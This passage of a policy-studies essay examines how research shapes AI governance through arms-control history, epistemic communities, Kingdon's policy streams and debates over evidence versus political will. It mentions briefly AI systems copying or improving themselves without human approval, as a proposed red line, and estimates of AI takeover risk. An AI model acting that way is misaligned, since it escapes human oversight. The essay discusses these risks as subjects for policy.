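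The panel does list questions that it can't yet answer with confidence, such as how AI will affect jobs and how much AI would help people outside governments make biological weapons. But officials can learn from this list only where evidence is missing. Where experts interpret the evidence differently, officials would still want to know who holds which view and why.

Agreement between the two assessments counts for less than agreement between two separate teams would. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least four other members of the UN panel took part in the Bletchley series. The UN panel also cites the 2026 edition repeatedly, including as its source for the evidence dilemma.

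Governments have publicised both assessments. The Australian government has a web page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that summarises its findings and names the Australian adviser, but the page does not connect the findings to any Australian decision. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the same edition. The UN panel's report went to government delegations at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. This is evidence that the work reached officials, but not that they used it to make particular decisions (instrumental use).

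The ban on recommendations protects the scientists' standing, but other people can make the recommendations instead. At the launch of the panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said his message to governments was "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). AI researchers disagree about whether governments should wait.

### The dispute over waiting for evidence

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The state later received an expert report on the subject. Also in 2024, 17 researchers including Bommasani published the web essay *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They asked for a classification of the risks,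 research on how much AI adds to each, a classification of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to circumstances.

All 17, with three co-authors, developed the argument in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. The paper argues that policy should draw on scientific evidence and also help to produce it. One reason for caution is that a rule may rest on a mistaken idea of the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

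Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of the technical choices behind Bing Chat's threats to some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily. They can readily test whether a model makes openly racist statements, but subtler racist associations are harder to detect and can survive the training that removes those statements. There is also no data on a new kind of accident until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and engineers discounted safety warnings partly because of that record.

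Casper and colleagues use a quiz to illustrate their comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels. They remove the subjects from three statements and invite readers to guess which is which. One statement comes from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Another comes from a 1990 paper in which Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third comes from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

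The parallels that Casper and colleagues draw prove less than they seem to. People ask for more evidence in much the same words whether they want to protect an industry or the evidence really is thin. Casper and colleagues also picked disputes in which the warnings turned out to be right. A list of false alarms that led to costly rules would make waiting for evidence look wise. The parallels do show that a demand for evidence can be a tactic, so officials have good reason to ask who is making it. Five of the 2024 essay's 17 authors had ties to companies that the essay did not disclose. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

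Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. They think the opposite about process rules, which can produce the missing evidence and usually cost much less.

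They propose 15 measures of this kind. By their own count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one. Under the proposals, governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would register their frontier models, report serious incidents, and publish risk assessments by their own staff and by independent experts. The law would protect whistleblowers.

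The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The 2024 essay also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no specific role in any of them. The essay set a high standard of evidence for highly committal policies, which leaves room for lighter rules based on weaker evidence. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group for the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani in their paper. The two sides still differ over how urgently disclosure should be made compulsory and how specific researchers should be about the rules.

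Process rules and substantive rules also overlap more than Casper and colleagues suggest. One of their 15 measures would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, and they hope this will push developers towards better practice. A company that fears the comparison may change what it builds or delay a release. The process rule would then have some of the effect of a substantive one, so a sceptic could fairly ask for more evidence before accepting it.

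### When waiting stops paying

Both international assessments describe the official's problem as an evidence dilemma, a choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting at the risk of acting too late. Simple arithmetic with invented figures shows what the choice depends on.

Suppose a government suspects that new AI models will enable serious cyberattacks. A strict rule would prevent the attacks but cost £10 billion. If the danger is real, each year without the rule will cause £40 billion of damage. A research programme would settle the question in one year, and the government would then adopt the rule only if it were needed. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real.

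- If the government acts now, it pays £10 billion whatever the truth is.
- If it waits and the danger is not real, it pays nothing.
- If it waits and the danger is real, it pays £50 billion: £40 billion in damage and £10 billion for the rule.

The expected cost of waiting is therefore £50 billion × *p*, which is less than the £10 billion cost of acting early when *p* is below 20%. In general, the break-even probability is C / (C + L), where C is the cost of acting early and L is the extra damage from acting late. If the extra damage were £90 billion, the break-even probability would be 10%.

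This assumes the research gives an answer, which it may not. Suppose there is only a 50% chance of an answer within the year, and that without one the government will adopt the rule anyway. The expected cost of waiting, in billions of pounds, is then 40*p* for the year's damage, plus 5*p* for the rule if research shows it is needed, plus 5 for the rule if research settles nothing. The break-even probability falls from 20% to about 11%, because the case for waiting is weaker when the research is less likely to produce an answer.

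Suppose the government could also make developers report incidents, a process rule that costs £1 billion and guarantees an answer within the year. If *p* is 10%, acting now costs £10 billion, waiting without the reports costs £9.5 billion and waiting with them costs £6 billion. Somebody who wants to wait for evidence should therefore support the reporting duty, as Casper and colleagues argue. But if *p* is 30%, waiting with reports costs £16 billion, which is more than acting now, so the government should adopt the strict rule at once rather than rely on reports.

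In a real decision, the strict rule might not work, which strengthens the case for waiting. Developers might also release a new generation of models during the year, which weakens that case because the research would then be about the old ones. Scientists can help to estimate the damage, but weighing it against the cost to whoever pays for the rule is a value judgement.

Some experts also doubt that anyone can estimate *p* for the most extreme risks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that there are no past data to check such estimates against. An official who agrees with them still has to choose, but she can calculate what probability her choice implies. If she accepts the other figures in the example and decides to wait without a reporting duty, she is acting as though the probability were below 11%. She can then ask her advisers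 whether any of them would defend an estimate that low.

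## The view that ideas travel through communities of experts

When that official asks her advisers for an estimate, their answers depend on what they studied and whom they have worked with since. Supporters of this view think most research reaches government this way.

A published paper deals with the situation its author had in mind. An adviser who has read 50 papers can apply them to the minister's situation, answer objections on the spot, and come back the next week when the options have changed. The adviser may still be there two years later, when an accident puts the subject on the agenda and nobody has time to search the literature.

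University departments that train government staff could also influence many decisions, even if they never write a policy brief. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, points to surveys in which most senior civil servants in Western countries saw themselves as technicians, policymakers and brokers, while politicians mostly saw themselves as advocates and partisans. How far professionals sympathise with their agency's mission depends partly on their field and how specialised their training was. The US government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983.

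But governments choose their advisers. A minister who wants looser rules can hire an economist who already favours them, and the economist's ideas will then appear in policy without anyone having changed their mind.

### When governments turn to an epistemic community

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Members can come from different disciplines, but they share four things. The scientists who worked on the ozone layer, one of the cases in the special issue, are a convenient illustration:

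- Values that give them a reason to act, such as a wish to protect people from avoidable environmental harm.
- Beliefs about causes, such as the belief that certain chemicals in fridges and spray cans destroy ozone.
- Standards for judging evidence, such as which atmospheric measurements to trust.
- A policy aim, such as limiting production of those chemicals.

Members of an epistemic community must share more than a faith in the scientific method, because people who have that faith can still read ambiguous data differently. The thousands of researchers who attend NeurIPS are not an epistemic community by this definition, since they disagree about what advanced AI will do and what governments should do about it, but a smaller group among them could be.

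In Haas's account, influence starts with officials' uncertainty. They don't understand how a problem works, or can't tell how other countries will respond to it, so they need someone to interpret it. They often admit this only after a crisis, although a community of experts can cause the shock itself by publishing an alarming result. Its members then need access to ministries and international secretariats. The more positions they hold there, the more routine their view of the problem becomes, and it can survive there after the crisis has passed.

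Scholars disagree about why leaders defer to experts. Some expect leaders to listen to anyone who offers credible technical advice, while others expect them to accept only advice that serves their existing aims. Haas responds to the second group that leaders in a new and confusing situation may not know which course serves their own interests, so experts can influence what leaders want as well as how they pursue it. This is possible, but it should happen less often as a subject becomes familiar and parties settle into positions on it.

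Haas also concedes a good deal to sceptics. Earlier studies had found that scientists had, at best, a slight and passing influence on American policy. When experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the issue. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the special issue, found that economists could agree on a plan for the world economy after the Second World War only in areas away from the main political fights. Haas also notes that agreement among experts can be dangerous, citing Stephen Van Evera's work on the "cult of the offensive", the belief in the advantages of attacking first that European military planners shared before 1914.

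The theory's popularity has grown more than the evidence for it. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that research had moved little beyond the 1992 special issue and consisted mostly of single case studies of scientists. Researchers who study a single case tend to choose one in which the experts had an effect, so the literature provides little evidence of how often expert communities form and achieve nothing.

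### How American experts developed arms control

The best-known of these cases is nuclear arms control. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argues that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the ideas and practice of arms control that both superpowers came to share. The experts had an unusual advantage because two nuclear powers had never fought a nuclear war. With no experience to draw on, leaders based their expectations on the experts' theories and abstract models.

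In the 1950s, governments mostly talked about disarmament, meaning the removal of weapons, and the talks made no progress. In late 1958, American and Soviet delegations met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. They reached no agreement, but several of the American advisers came home convinced that the subject needed serious study. Physicists, economists and political scientists, many of them at Harvard, MIT and the RAND Corporation, studied it over the next two years. In 1960 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences held a summer study on arms control, and its journal *Daedalus* published a special issue that became a standard text.

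Their central idea was that two enemies could stay armed and still cooperate to avoid a war that neither wanted. They thought the danger depended on whether either side could gain by striking first, and concluded that even defences against missiles could make both sides less safe.

An invented example shows why. Each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of the victim's. The remaining 100 could still devastate the attacker, so neither side attacks. Now one side builds a defence that stops 95% of incoming missiles. Only five of the 100 would get through, and in a crisis the defended side's leaders might think they could survive a war they started. The other side would need 20,000 missiles to get 100 through after an attack. It would probably start building them, and its rival would respond. A treaty that limits defences removes the reason for this race.

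The example also shows that the theory assumes leaders calculate in this way and know roughly how well the defence works, and that an accident won't start the war instead.

The experts gained access quickly. After John F. Kennedy won the presidency in 1960, he made Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who had been at the Geneva talks, his science adviser. McGeorge Bundy, a Harvard dean, became national security adviser. In 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave arms control a permanent office and staff.

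### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The same people also talked to Soviet scientists, mainly through the Pugwash conferences, private meetings that began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Participants came as individuals, so they could discuss an idea without committing their governments. The Soviet participants were often senior figures in the Academy of Sciences with contacts in the Soviet leadership. Wiesner attended the 1960 Moscow meeting a few weeks before he joined the White House.

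From 1964 the Americans used these meetings to argue against missile defence. Many of their Soviet colleagues, like Soviet leaders, found the argument strange because they saw nothing threatening about protecting a city. When Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, made the case to Premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in June 1967, Kosygin rejected it angrily. Five years later, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It allowed each side two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each, and its preamble gave the arms controllers' argument that limiting defences would help curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war.

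Much of this is documented. The theory appeared in print before it became policy, people who had helped develop it took senior posts, and the Pugwash meetings took place. The treaty also closely matches the theory on a point that most people find counterintuitive.

Adler has to infer the rest, starting with the claim that the experts persuaded American leaders to limit defences. By 1969 those leaders had other reasons to do so. Missile defence was expensive, an attacker could overwhelm it, and people near the proposed sites were protesting. That August the Senate split 50–50 on whether to stop spending on the American system. The experts had helped to create some of this opposition, so the explanations overlap, but a president facing that Senate might have wanted a treaty without being persuaded by the experts' theory.

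The second inference is that the Soviet leadership learned the idea from its scientists, who had learned it at Pugwash. Adler's article appeared within weeks of the Soviet Union's collapse, before historians could make much use of Soviet archives. Soviet leaders may also have worried about falling behind in an expensive technology that their rival was about to deploy. Pugwash probably made the American position understandable in Moscow, but it is much less certain that it changed the Soviet decision.

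The safest conclusion is that the community had a large influence on how both governments thought. It gave them a reason to see a limit on defences as good for both sides, and interests that had little to do with theory then helped make a deal attractive in 1972. The community's influence on the Vietnam War and on nuclear strategy more widely is a separate and harder question.

### Wilson's case against the arms controllers

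In *Strange stability*, a history of Adler's experts, Wilson (2025) rejects as a myth their image as independent scientists who restrained a government from within. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he gives two objections to the usual story.

The first concerns "strategic stability", a condition in which neither side would strike first even in a crisis. Wilson says that American strategists talked about protecting their retaliatory weapons before they talked about stability, and that they went on to use the concept flexibly and sometimes inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. This differs from the usual account, in which experts discovered the theory and then derived policies from it, such as putting missiles in submarines where an enemy can't find them.

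The second concerns the experts' employers. Many of the experts represented weapons contractors and other institutions of the national security state, and their arguments about stability always ended in a call for more research to make better weapons. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Strange Stability*, the scientists who advised the government and warned the public were also developing the weapons. The publisher's summary, on Foyles' page for the book, adds that some of them criticised missile development in public while supporting lavish funding for it in private.

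Wilson thinks this closed off a more radical option. Arms controllers worked hard to show that disarmament was utopian, arguing that nobody could verify it and that whichever side rearmed first would have a huge advantage. Wilson points out that this argument was convenient for military research organisations, but the problem of verification was also real. Financial ties alone do not prove much either, because few people in 1960 could have understood missiles without having worked for someone who built them. The inconsistency is more damaging, because if the same concept supported whatever policy an adviser's employer needed, it was not guiding anyone's advice.

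His most dramatic example is also the most disputed. In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published an article against missile defence in *Scientific American*, which later scientists took as a model of public dissent by insiders. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, a blog post about the book, relates Wilson's version. The two men first submitted a draft that supported the weapon, the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it, and both had contracts with weapons makers at the time. (Matias is not a historian and says so. He also campaigns for independent research on technology, so the story suits him.)

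Wilson also wrote about the episode in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In April 2026, a response on the magazine's site (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) called his article "troublingly flawed but also challenging". It asked whether anyone outside the magazine had reviewed the article, and whether the editors had examined all ten archival documents it seemed to depend on. These questions are a reason not to base the case against the arms controllers on Bethe and Garwin, though they don't refute Wilson.

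### What remains of Adler's account

Even if Wilson is right about everything, Adler's description of how the ideas travelled would still be mostly right. A small network would still have worked out a doctrine, taken it into the White House and explained it to Soviet scientists. Its ties to contractors might even help to explain why officials trusted it. Wilson's evidence also concerns Americans. The Soviet leadership had no reason to care about the profits of American companies, so any influence Pugwash had in Moscow did not depend on who was paying the American participants.

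This objection weakens Adler's explanation of what happened in Washington. If experts used "stability" to defend programmes that they and their employers already wanted, then some of their apparent influence was legitimating use. The group would also fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community less well, because members are supposed to share causal beliefs and standards for testing them, and a concept that can support any policy provides neither.

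The treaty doesn't clearly support either man's account. A company that hoped to build missile defences around American cities lost a great deal of business, which suggests that the theory had some influence of its own. But the treaty allowed research on fixed, land-based defences to continue, and according to Matias, Wilson sees "development without deployment" as the doctrine that kept the money coming. On that reading, manufacturers lost a contract but the laboratories were largely unharmed. A historian could distinguish between the two accounts by finding cases in which stability required one policy and an adviser's clients wanted another, then checking what the adviser recommended in private.

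Adler and Wilson agree that a small, well-connected group had great influence over how governments thought about nuclear weapons. Adler explains how such a group can succeed, and Wilson warns that its success doesn't show that its advice was disinterested.

### AI researchers as an epistemic community

Matthijs Maas applied Adler's case to AI in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). One of his three lessons from the nuclear experience was that organised communities of experts can be effective in bringing about arms control. The obvious candidate for such a community in AI was the campaign against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision.

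Belfield describes that campaign up to 2019. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in early 2013, and later that year the states in a UN weapons convention agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. In 2015 researchers published an open letter that about 4,500 AI and robotics specialists eventually signed. In 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, and KAIST soon promised not to develop such weapons. The campaign had put autonomous weapons on the international agenda by 2019 but had not produced a ban or stopped military research.

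To judge the community's prospects more generally, Belfield used five conditions that Cross had drawn from the literature on when experts persuade governments.

| Condition | Belfield's evidence in 2020 | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | AI's effects were new, complex and politically salient | Less novelty, but continuing uncertainty |
| Experts have access to decision-makers and understand them | Researchers met senior officials and anticipated national positions in the weapons talks | Access would continue |
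| The field has respected data, a technical subject and aims that fit existing institutions | There were figures on bias and errors in machine learning | Better data, except on the human cost of autonomous weapons |
| Experts act early or in a technical phase | Researchers helped to set the terms of debate in 2015 | The terms would harden, so experts would have to work on later stages |
| Experts are more credible and united than their rivals | Researchers agreed that companies and governments should take the risks seriously | Unclear, especially on working with armed forces |

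Belfield thought the period of greatest influence might be shrinking. The conditions are useful as a checklist, but loose enough that a sympathetic observer can usually find some evidence for each. He also counts new institutes and sets of principles among the community's achievements, but these are at most a step towards a government decision.

Belfield's paper also offers a rival explanation, the bargaining power of AI researchers as workers. They were scarce, and companies paid even inexperienced ones $300,000 or more a year. In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and within two months Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield presents this as both worker bargaining and expert persuasion, though bargaining probably explains it better. Google's managers didn't need employees to explain the technology,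 but they did need to keep their staff. Researchers don't have this kind of leverage over a legislature.

### From research institutes to government posts

Until the 2000s, someone who wanted a career studying catastrophic risks from AI had almost nowhere to work. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and CSER in Cambridge in 2012. Belfield lists several later ones, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley in August 2016 and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence that October. Researchers at Oxford formed the Centre for the Governance of AI, which became independent in 2021. In Washington, Georgetown University founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, followed in 2020.

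These places gave people an income and a reputation before governments had much interest in the subject, so that experts were available when interest arrived. Jason Matheny, who had once worked at the Oxford institute, was CSET's founding director. He joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security, and left in 2022 to run RAND. Ben Buchanan went from CSET to the White House in the same period and later became President Biden's special adviser on AI. In 2024 Paul Christiano, who had founded a non-profit research group on AI alignment, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. (Donors have also paid for fellowships that place people in government offices.)

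An expert can also gain access without taking a government job. TIME profiled Jess Whittlestone, who held research posts at both Cambridge centres before becoming head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit, she spent much of her time advising British officials on the technical details behind AI policy. She had also taken part in unofficial diplomacy with Chinese AI researchers and worked on safety policy with AI companies.

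These careers satisfy Haas's condition of access, but they are weaker evidence of influence than Adler's case. The arms controllers had a distinctive theory that later appeared in a treaty, whereas an appointment shows only that someone with certain views worked in government. Matheny had also run a US intelligence research agency before he founded CSET, so the White House might well have hired him even if no AI safety community had existed.

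### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The nearest equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. The first took place in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University.

At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists signed a statement. In it, they recalled that coordination among scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, and they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

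The statement shows that experts from rival countries can agree on specific dangers, which is roughly where Pugwash stood in the mid-1960s. In Adler's account, scientists on each side then had to persuade their own leaders, and the leaders had to find that a limit served their interests. That second step is harder with AI. Governments were the only buyers of missile defences, whereas companies sell AI to everyone. Satellites could see the large radars that missile defences needed, but an inspector would have trouble detecting a system that can improve itself. A red line also needs an agreed test, and researchers are still arguing about how to measure such abilities.

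### The criticism that AI safety is a closed community

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single AI safety epistemic community. They studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

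Ahmed and colleagues use an imagined student to illustrate how the community's activities reinforce each other. The student worries about the ethics of AI and joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI. She follows debates on the community's forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers that colleagues post on the same forums. The community has shaped her concerns, influenced her choice of career and now supplies her evidence. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand how the community mixes moral conviction with claims to knowledge before they can evaluate those claims, particularly as policymakers have begun to rely on them. They add that large donations, including grants in 2022 from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's fund, helped the community grow.

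Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, gives reasons to doubt that the community is insular. Its members come from many countries and professions, and some build AI for a living and could lose money from strict rules. Officials in the United States, Britain, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, Japan have taken up its concerns, so the community is hard to accuse of serving one nation. But Frazier also says that nobody can define the community precisely, and he counts people who share some of its worries without calling themselves members. A group defined this loosely will almost inevitably look diverse. An international network can also have a narrow range of views if its members all read the same forums.

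Defenders have a better answer in Haas's definition, under which every epistemic community has shared values, shared beliefs and its own standards of evidence. That includes the ozone scientists, who turned out to be right. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community and did not study its rivals in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than, for example, the community of researchers who work on bias and other present harms. Not all members of the AI safety community keep to themselves, either. Whittlestone co-wrote a paper against dividing AI's risks into near-term and long-term ones, and urged British officials to consult AI ethics experts around the 2023 summit. She told TIME she was almost worried that the attention to extreme risks had gone too far.

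Frazier doubts the community's power more than its openness. A public letter calling for a moratorium on AI development attracted headlines but, in his view, did nothing to slow the technology. He judged this by whether the largest companies had changed their long-term plans, a very demanding standard that the arms controllers would not have met for most of the 1960s.

The closed-community criticism matters most when an official judges a claim by how many experts agree with it. Suppose she asks five advisers from five institutions how likely a dangerous capability is, and all of them say about 30%. If four of them took the figure from the same forum forecast, she has only two independent estimates. She can't tell this from their job titles, so she has to ask each of them where the number came from.

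## The view that political power and money decide which research is used

The most sceptical view of research and policy is that powerful people decide what they want and somebody can usually find research that supports it, so better research does little to change the outcome. On this view, it is normal for an official to trace every estimate to its origin and still be unable to act on the answer, for example because her minister has promised companies that there will be no new rules, or because the Treasury refuses to pay.

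This view can hold even if officials neither lie about evidence nor ignore it. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of knowledge, from ambiguity, where people can understand the same problem in several ways. Research can reduce uncertainty, but ambiguity ends when somebody gets one understanding of the problem accepted, and that understanding determines which research people ask for. A government that sees smoking as an epidemic will rely on its health department, which wants studies of lung cancer. If it sees tobacco as a valuable commodity, it will rely on its trade and finance departments, which want figures on exports and tax. Both sets of officials could use good research honestly and choose opposite policies.

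Governments can likewise treat advanced AI as a danger, a source of growth or a contest with a rival country. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises a study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced what the US Congress discussed when the subject was the economy. Public attention to the ethics of AI had no such effect, even though members of Congress were discussing ethics more themselves.

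### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known account of how timing and politics affect a proposal's chances in 1984, after studying the US federal government. He described three streams that run largely independently of each other:

- The problem stream contains the conditions that officials have come to believe they should do something about, often after an accident or complaints from the public.
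- The policy stream contains proposals, which academics, civil servants and other specialists draft, criticise and revise.
- The politics stream contains elections, changes of government, shifts in public mood and campaigns by interest groups.

A policy window opens when, at the same time, officials are worried about a problem, a workable proposal exists, and politicians have a reason to adopt it. The window closes when attention moves elsewhere.

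Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which solutions often exist before anyone has found a problem for them. He writes that people promote solutions partly out of self-interest, such as to keep a job or expand their unit, in a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*.

Kingdon thought officials often could not follow the textbook order of identifying a problem, commissioning options and choosing the best. He argued that attention moves quickly, while a major proposal can take years or decades to become workable and familiar. By the time a policy window opens, according to a line Cairney quotes, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch".

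Later work by Herweg and colleagues, reviewed by Signé, separates the window in which an issue reaches the agenda from the one in which a government adopts a policy. Vetoes and party numbers matter more in the second. Birkland found that a disaster's chance of opening a window depends partly on whether its causes are clear and whether organised groups are ready to use it. Politicians may also adopt an idea too vague to carry out. Cairney gives the example of British governments, which embraced "prevention" in public services with little discussion of what anyone would do differently.

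Kingdon's framework is hard to test because a scholar can explain almost any adopted policy as the meeting of three streams. Researchers published 311 applications of it between 2000 and 2014, and Cairney complains that most scholars use it superficially. Kingdon also developed it in a system with two parties and divided powers, where no single person controls much. The point about timing is easier to defend because it depends only on attention being brief and drafting being slow.

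### A finished proposal and no window

Suppose a researcher has finished a scheme for licensing frontier models, with cost estimates and draft clauses, and the government has just promised to cut regulation. She has done everything that proponents of the relevance view recommend. If Kingdon is right, further work on the paper will hardly improve the scheme's chances of being adopted this year.

She can keep the scheme up to date and wait. Kingdon compared people in her position to surfers waiting for a big wave, but some policy windows are predictable. Howlett, whom Cairney cites, found that elections were the most frequent source of policy windows in Canada. She may therefore do better to prepare for the next election than for an accident.

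She can also take the scheme to another government. Campaigners for a smoking ban in Scotland presented it as a public health issue, which the Scottish Parliament controlled, rather than a workplace safety issue, which Westminster controlled. Cairney at first thought there might be many such moves, but saw no other in the next ten years.

A third option is to look for proposals that also serve a goal the government already has. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends this and gives the example of using AI to develop vaccines, which could appeal to a government interested in growth and also protect people from engineered diseases. The article stresses that the proposal must genuinely serve the government's goal. That limits the option, because describing a licensing scheme as a growth policy doesn't make it one. The researcher could work on vaccines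 instead, but then she would be choosing her subject to suit political demand.

Large technology companies have less need to wait than most academics, who have only a proposal. Signé reports that Khanal and colleagues argue these companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs" who work in all three streams. They draw attention to some problems over others, present their own products as solutions, and pay for both lobbying and research.

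### The claim that political will is the bottleneck

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the head of the think tank CeSIA argues that governments already know enough to act on AI. He wants the AI safety field to move effort from research to advocacy. CeSIA does this kind of advocacy, and he tells readers to discount his argument because of that conflict of interest.

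His main evidence is that companies and governments neglect measures they already know about. When the organisation SaferAI rated AI companies' risk management, Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 59%. Governments could also require firms that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus. The American government's AI Action Plan mentioned such screening, but screening is still not compulsory.

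He blames ignorance. He estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He bases this largely on two years of his own meetings in European and international institutions. He thought at least a third of the policymakers he had met in international forums did not know that serious people consider the risk a big problem.

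He also searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The term "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A commenter checked the same submissions with an AI model and found that 108, or 7%, used different words to raise loss of control or similar concerns. The author agreed that his search for "takeover" had been too narrow, but replied that only about nine submissions discussed outcomes such as human extinction or disempowerment.

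Even a perfect search would provide little evidence about his estimate, because he presents the submissions as evidence about civil-society organisations, and an organisation's silence in a consultation doesn't show whom a minister has talked to. The remaining evidence is his meetings. They make it believable that many senior officials have never discussed the subject properly, but they can't show whether the share is 55% or 95%.

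His figures on access are firmer. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023. Industry had 84, civil society had 12 and academics had one. Meetings are only a rough guide to influence, since the EU adopted its AI Act the following year despite industry's greater access. But a single meeting gave academics very little chance to explain their work.

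The post leaves open whether officials don't know about the risk or lack a motive to act on it. If they don't know, someone can tell them, and people who put their faith in evidence would agree. One commenter, who had worked in corporate lobbying, argued that American policymakers want money and votes, so changing their beliefs will be very difficult unless donors or the public want the same thing.

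The post's evidence on persuasion fits the harsher view fairly well. The author cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective methods known, moved people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. He infers that a 30-minute meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, so advocates must repeat themselves. Someone else could conclude that a lack of conversations was never the main obstacle. But he also gives an example of successful advocacy, in which one employee of the campaign group ControlAI organised Canadian members of parliament from several parties to sign a statement, which led to hearings on superintelligence. This required no new research, though hearings are still a long way from a law.

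### What willing officials still need

The best reply to this view is that an official who wants to act still needs something that works. *Position* (2024) argues that governments need targeted technical research to put current regulatory proposals into effect. It also warns that poor rules could keep small companies out of the market and protect large ones.

The EU's politicians had enough will to require "state of the art" evaluations, and the Center for AI Policy was eager to make developers buy insurance. But neither knew exactly what to ask for, and more advocacy would not have helped them work it out.

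SaferAI's ratings support both sides. The best-rated company scores 35% and could reach 59% by copying what other companies already do. No company has shown how to get from 59% to 100%. Some of the missing practices may be in papers that companies have ignored, but others may not have been invented yet.

The quality of a policy also affects how much political will can achieve. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose figures the post uses, guessed that a strong international agreement would reduce the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. His later figure was about 19%, and he commented on the post that the reduction depends a lot on how well governments carry out the agreement. These are one person's guesses, but his point about quality doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

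*A key bottleneck for effective AI governance*, another forum post, suggests connecting the two kinds of work by having researchers ask policymakers what they want to regulate, find a technical solution, and return with a proposal that includes it. This would help officials who already want to regulate something, but it gives other officials no reason to start regulating.

Kingdon's account explains why neither side can wait for the other. If a proposal takes three years to develop and a policy window lasts six months, someone has to start work before officials show interest. The political-will post partly accepts this, but adds that in a crisis governments pick up the plans of people they already trust. Whether the next researcher should write or lobby therefore depends on the subject. DNA screening seems to need lobbying more, while insurance for AI developers still needs someone to work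 out the amount.

### Donors, congressional fellowships and RAND

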